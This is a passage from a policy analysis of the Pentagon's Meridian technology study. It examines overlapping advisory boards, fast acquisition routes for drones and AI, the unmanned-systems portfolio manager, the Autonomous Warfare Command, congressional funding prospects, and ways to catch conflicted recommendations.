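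It is harder to explain why Hegseth did not use his own new advisory board. In January 2026 he merged the Defense Science Board with the Defense Innovation Board, a group of technology and business leaders formed in 2016. The Department of War said in *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026) that it was moving away from "indecisive overlapping groups" that delay results. A second round of appointments brought the new board to 33 members, according to the department.

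The Science, Technology and Innovation Board, set up by Michael's office, says on its website that its job is to solve "complex national security problems" for the department's leaders. John Betz, a retired MITRE fellow who helped to modernise GPS, sits on the board. Eight months after the merger, Hegseth gave a very similar job to another panel, also under Michael and with MITRE's help, which by the department's own reasoning overlaps with the board.

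The new board also follows the procedures that the watchdogs say Meridian skipped. The Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026) gave the dates of a three-day meeting in Huntsville, Alabama, in May and named the federal official responsible. The meeting itself was closed to the public.

Standing boards can get results, but a defender of Meridian can argue, with some justification, that such boards are slow and rarely get the full attention of a secretary or of people like Musk. The Defense Innovation Board took about 15 months to write its principles for the ethical use of AI, which the department adopted four months later, in February 2020.

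Washington Technology's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026) says the department also followed that board's advice to move to large-scale cloud computing. The delay came after the advice, so a faster study would not have shortened it. The Pentagon awarded Microsoft a contract worth up to $10 billion in 2019, spent almost two years in disputes with losing bidders, cancelled the contract, and divided the work among four companies in December 2022.

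The reply is also weaker now than it would have been in 2025, because Hegseth designed the merged board for speed. Michael told MITRE that the board "ensures that ideas on the bleeding edge move quickly from concept to the field". If he is right, the board could have taken on Meridian's question, given a 120-day deadline and a few extra experts. The department has not explained why the board might still be too slow.

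SCSP names two of the other offices that work on the same subject, the Joint Staff's J7 directorate and the defense secretary's office for strategy, plans and force development. A short study could help by combining their work. It would be most useful if one of those offices then took over the forecast, because MITRE's contract may end and the co-directors may turn to other things before anyone can tell whether the forecast was right.

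## How recommendations could become weapons programmes

Someone will have to take charge of Meridian's list of weapons, as well as its forecast. After 28 January, officials will have to turn each item they want to pursue into a requirement, find money for it, sign a contract and test the result. This usually takes years for an entirely new weapon. But Hegseth spent much of 2026 setting up faster routes for drones and AI, and a recommendation that qualifies for one of these routes could reach a contractor by the summer.

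### The ordinary route

Hegseth first has to decide which findings to accept. The department has not described how he will do this, but he doesn't need a formal process. He could sign a memo telling the armed services which findings to act on.

A service then writes a requirement. Since Hegseth cancelled the old 300-day process, the services approve most of their own requirements. A joint council ranks the military's most pressing problems, and a board led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs tries to match money to them. The Joint Acceleration Reserve is a fund for promising solutions that no service has budgeted for.

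Next, the weapon needs a line in the president's budget request. Officials begin preparing each request more than a year before the fiscal year starts on 1 October, and they settle most of it by the previous December. By law, the fiscal 2028 request is due on 1 February 2027. Meridian's deadline is four days earlier, too late to add much to the request.

Presidents often miss the February date, though. The fiscal 2027 request came out on 3 April 2026 (Erickson and Jones, 2026, *Trump's budget proposes massive defense spending with 10% cut to other programs*). A similar delay in 2027 would give Hegseth about nine weeks to add something to the request. Late additions tend to be small, because each one takes money from a programme that somebody has already defended.

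Congress deals with the request in two bills. The defence authorization act sets policy and approves programmes, and the appropriations act provides the money. If Congress hasn't passed the appropriations act by 1 October, it usually extends the old funding through a continuing resolution, under which the department generally can't start new programmes. Fiscal 2025 was the first full year the armed forces spent under one, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

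### One interceptor on two calendars

Suppose again that the study recommends a cheap interceptor against drones. The table shows its timeline on the ordinary route and on the quickest one. The law sets the budget dates, but the other dates are rough estimates that assume nothing goes badly wrong.

| Step | As a new programme | By the quickest route |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth accepts the finding | February 2027 | February 2027 |
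| Officials write a requirement | Summer 2027 | March 2027 |
| Money | Fiscal 2029 request, due 7 February 2028 | Existing funds, or a transfer in spring 2027 |
| Congress | Votes during 2028; money from 1 October 2028 at the earliest | Committees review a large transfer; no floor vote |
| Contract | First half of 2029 | Prototype agreement in summer 2027 |
| Testing | 2029–30 | Winter of 2027–28 |
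| Useful numbers in service | 2031 or later | Late 2028 |

A programme on the ordinary route would save about a year if it were included in the fiscal 2028 budget request. Otherwise, its money would arrive five weeks before the November 2028 presidential election, and the next administration would sign the contract. Hegseth therefore has a strong reason to use the quicker route for the programmes he most wants.

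The easiest way to move quickly is to use money Congress has already provided for similar work. A counter-drone office with a research budget can try a new interceptor without asking for a new budget line.

If that budget is too small, the department can ask for a reprogramming, which moves money from one purpose to another. It can make small moves on its own, but by long-standing practice it seeks advance approval from the four defence committees for large ones and for new programmes. In 2019, however, the Pentagon moved $1 billion towards a border wall over the committees' objections. Congress also limits the yearly total and forbids transfers to anything it has refused to fund.

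The department can also avoid a slow contract by using an "other transaction" agreement, which is exempt from most purchasing rules, to pay a company to build a prototype. If the company won that work in a competition and the prototype succeeds, the department can order production from it without another competition. For a product Anduril already sells, the Army could skip the prototype and order under its existing contract with the company.

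Replicator, an earlier drone programme, used these shortcuts. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, promised thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. The department paid for the first ones partly through reprogramming and chose several products already in production, including Anduril's. By the deadline the armed forces reportedly had only hundreds. That is still much faster than a normal programme, but the late 2028 date in the table could easily slip.

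### The manager for unmanned systems

The interceptor would probably go to the portfolio manager for unmanned systems, a post that Hegseth created on 29 June 2026. His order, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), covers small and medium aerial drones, uncrewed boats and submarines, ground robots, swarming software and weapons that stop drones. The manager reports to the deputy secretary and can:

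- decide whether a programme moves to its next stage;
- change what the services request for drones in their budgets, with the deputy secretary settling disputes;
- ask for reprogramming;
- choose a contracting office and tell it to use rapid agreements;
- oversee operational tests, decide when a system is ready for mass production, and halt its fielding.

In most programmes, different officials hold these powers and can catch one another's mistakes. Giving most of the powers to one person should save months of negotiation, but a manager who favours a particular drone too strongly could get it far into development before anyone objected.

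The portfolio excludes existing major programmes and covers aerial drones only up to 1,320 pounds, far lighter than Anduril's jet-powered robot wingman. The Air Force would therefore still handle a recommendation to buy 1,000 wingmen, unless Hegseth or his deputy added the aircraft to the portfolio. Software like Anduril's Lattice is already included.

The manager, the official most likely to act on Meridian, gets administrative support from the office of Emil Michael, who commissioned the study. Michael also sits on the executive board that advises the manager. But Hegseth limited the board to government employees and military personnel, so Musk and Luckey could not join it as outside advisers. Its other members include the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the department's chief buyer and the civilian heads of the services, all of whom have other spending priorities.

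### Project Agincourt and the Autonomous Warfare Command

The Autonomous Warfare Command is much further from being able to buy anything. The separate budget and buying authority that Edwards describes are still only planned. Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", and the department needs legislation to get them, according to Vincent (2026), *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone*.

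A temporary team called Project Agincourt is setting up the command. Hegseth named it after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen beat a larger, expensively armoured French army. Owen West, a former Goldman Sachs energy trader, leads the team with Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. West is on leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, which is also industry's main contact with the unmanned-systems manager.

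On 30 November West and Strasiser sent senior leaders a one-page timetable, which Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained:

- *4 December 2026*: tell the services to create career fields for robotics;
- *31 December*: confer with Congress on the powers the command needs;
- *7 January 2027*: send Trump a nominee for commander;
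- *1 October 2027*: reach initial operational capability, meaning that the command can do a basic version of its job.

If Congress doesn't act, they wrote, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Hegseth could delegate some buying powers to the command, but he can't appropriate money for it. Full independence can take more than a decade. Cyber Command, which the Pentagon set up in 2010, gained direct control of most of its budget only in 2024.

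The services are already adjusting. Scanlon (2026) reported in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* that an Army memo of 1 October ordered a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. Two weeks later, Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth said each service would set up its own component of the new Autonomous Warfare Command.

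Agincourt's leaders may not want Meridian's list. In an October open letter, West and Strasiser proposed giving front-line units the money and authority to make buying decisions, according to *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Hegseth told the Quantico audience that Ukraine's lesson "is not that one type of drone wins wars", but that armies need a system built to adapt. If he means it, a battalion that finds a better interceptor should be able to buy it, regardless of what the 21 panel members recommended the previous winter. Meridian would then be more useful for advice on factories, software standards and parts supply, which a battalion can't arrange for itself.

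### The AI strategy

Findings about AI could move faster still, because the department can often use new software without building a factory. Hegseth released his AI strategy on 12 January 2026 with two other memos, and also put several technology offices under Michael, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI* (2026). The strategy has seven priority projects:

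| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Combat units and engineers try out new ways of fighting with AI |
| Agent Network | AI agents help to plan campaigns and manage battles |
| Ender's Foundry | Better simulations of combat |
| Open Arsenal | Quicker use of intelligence in weapons |
| Project Grant | More flexible ways to deter an enemy |
| GenAI.mil | Commercial AI models for the department's staff |
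| Enterprise Agents | AI agents for office work |

If Meridian's panel concluded that one operator could direct 50 drones, Swarm Forge could test the claim with a real unit within months. This would be a good use of the study, since a cheap experiment could show that the panel was wrong before anyone wrote that number into a requirement. Such speed is less reassuring if the panel recommends using AI models more widely, because the department could, for example, expand its use of SpaceX's Grok without starting a programme that outsiders would notice.

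### Biotechnology and directed energy

Neither biotechnology nor directed energy appears to have a manager with powers comparable to those of the unmanned-systems manager. A joint office under Michael helps move laser research into service programmes, and the department supports BioMADE, an institute that helps companies scale up biological manufacturing. These bodies can pay for research or pilot plants, but they can't direct a service's purchases as that manager can.

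Lasers that shoot down drones avoid this problem because they count as counter-drone weapons, which fall within the manager's portfolio. A laser meant to stop ballistic missiles would have to be managed elsewhere, perhaps under Golden Dome, which has its own manager. Biotechnology has no similar way around the problem, and a new vaccine or protective drug would normally also need approval from the Food and Drug Administration.

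The faster routes therefore favour the fields where Anduril and SpaceX already sell products, even if Musk and Luckey give balanced advice. If the panel recommended a drone and a biological sensor equally strongly, the drone would probably reach troops years earlier.

### What Congress has to approve

All of this depends on money that Congress may not provide. For fiscal 2027 the administration requested about $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a drone organisation that the portfolio manager now directs, according to the law blog Inside Government Contracts. That is roughly 240 times the $226 million or so that the group had previously received. The total request for drones and defences against them was about $74 billion.

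The administration wanted to pass $350 billion of its $1.5 trillion defence budget through reconciliation, a procedure that needs no Democratic votes. By late October, Republicans seemed unable to agree on the reconciliation bill, and officials were planning for a total closer to $1.1 trillion (Rainey, 2026, *Pentagon Lowers Its Sights on $1.5 Trillion Budget Request*). The new autonomous command's start-up money was supposed to come from the same bill (Myers, 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*).

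Senators have offered much less. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) is a draft spending bill from mid-November. *Defense, 2027*, a summary by the committee's Republicans, lists $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems among the bill's highlights. This includes an extra $3 billion for the drone group and $2 billion for the counter-drone task force, which is the most likely source of money for the interceptor. The committee spread the funds across the services to keep drones a joint priority, although Hegseth is trying to centralise control. Other parts of the bill may pay for more drones, but $6.2 billion is far short of $74 billion.

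The senators also had practical objections to one-time money. They noted in the explanatory statement that almost a year after Congress approved the last such sum, the department had obligated only half of it, and that a continuing resolution doesn't extend programmes funded this way. A company is more likely to build an interceptor factory if it expects $1 billion a year for five years than if it expects $5 billion once.

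Lawmakers are more willing to support a drone command than to fund it. *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee backed a four-star command for robot warfare in its version of the fiscal 2027 authorization act in June, three months before Hegseth's speech. *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026) reports that the House passed its own version in July by 216 votes to 212, authorising $1.15 trillion. There was no sign of a final text in early December, and temporary funding for the whole government runs out on 11 December.

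Democrats won November's midterm elections, and the new Congress, which will sit from January 2027 until January 2029, will deal with both budgets that could carry Meridian's recommendations. Myers (2026) writes in *Cancellations, investigations, and even impeachment could be ahead under Democratic Congress* that the command could "crumble without funding" under a Democratic Congress. Even under Republican control, lawmakers and the Pentagon disagreed publicly for a year, according to Field (2026) in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*.

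Mark Cancian, a defence budget expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reviewed seven of Hegseth's initiatives on 20 October. In *Reshaping Defense*, Cancian (2026) found that some have bipartisan support and some face opposition, but "all face a long process". His summary covers drone buying, older weapons, supply chains, officers and bases, but not Meridian, so it is better evidence about the offices that would carry out the study's advice than about the study itself. In *Time to Accept Risk in Defense Acquisitions*, Dumbacher and Horowitz are more sympathetic to Hegseth's push for speed, but also warn that it could run into the bureaucratic obstacles that hampered earlier reforms.

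### Who could catch a conflicted recommendation

Meridian will probably have little influence on whether the Pentagon buys more drones, since Hegseth had already requested $74 billion for them and appointed people to spend it. The study could have more influence on which drones the department buys, especially if money is short. The drone group could try almost every plausible design with $54 billion, but with a few billion it would have to choose, and an official list of preferred designs would be more useful.

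Hegseth is unlikely to catch a conflict of interest, because he chose the co-directors and their fields. Officials have the best chance of catching one when they write the requirement. If the study recommends an interceptor with a range of 10 kilometres, an Army engineer could ask why 5 wouldn't do, and a cost analyst could calculate what the extra range adds to the price. Neither needs to prove bad faith. The portfolio manager's duty to enforce open technical standards should also help, because open standards make it harder to write a requirement that only one company's software can meet.

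Congress can examine a new programme closely because the department has to justify the budget line in writing and committee staff can ask where the idea came from. Congress would learn much less about an order under an existing contract, or a small project paid for from a broad research fund. The chairs of the new committees could partly fix this by asking the department to label any spending that follows from Meridian.

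A contracting officer could still exclude a bidder under the conflict-of-interest rules. But a rival that loses a prototype agreement generally can't ask the Government Accountability Office to review the choice, though it could with an ordinary contract. Testing comes last. It might show that the interceptor misses half its targets, but it wouldn't show whether the Pentagon should have bought a different one or paid half as much.

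The routes that could get a weapon to troops before Hegseth leaves office are thus the ones with the fewest outside checks. The portfolio manager's executive board could easily add a check by requiring two things before it approves anything from Meridian's list. These are the names of the panel members whose companies sell a similar product, and a comparison with at least one alternative that none of those companies makes.
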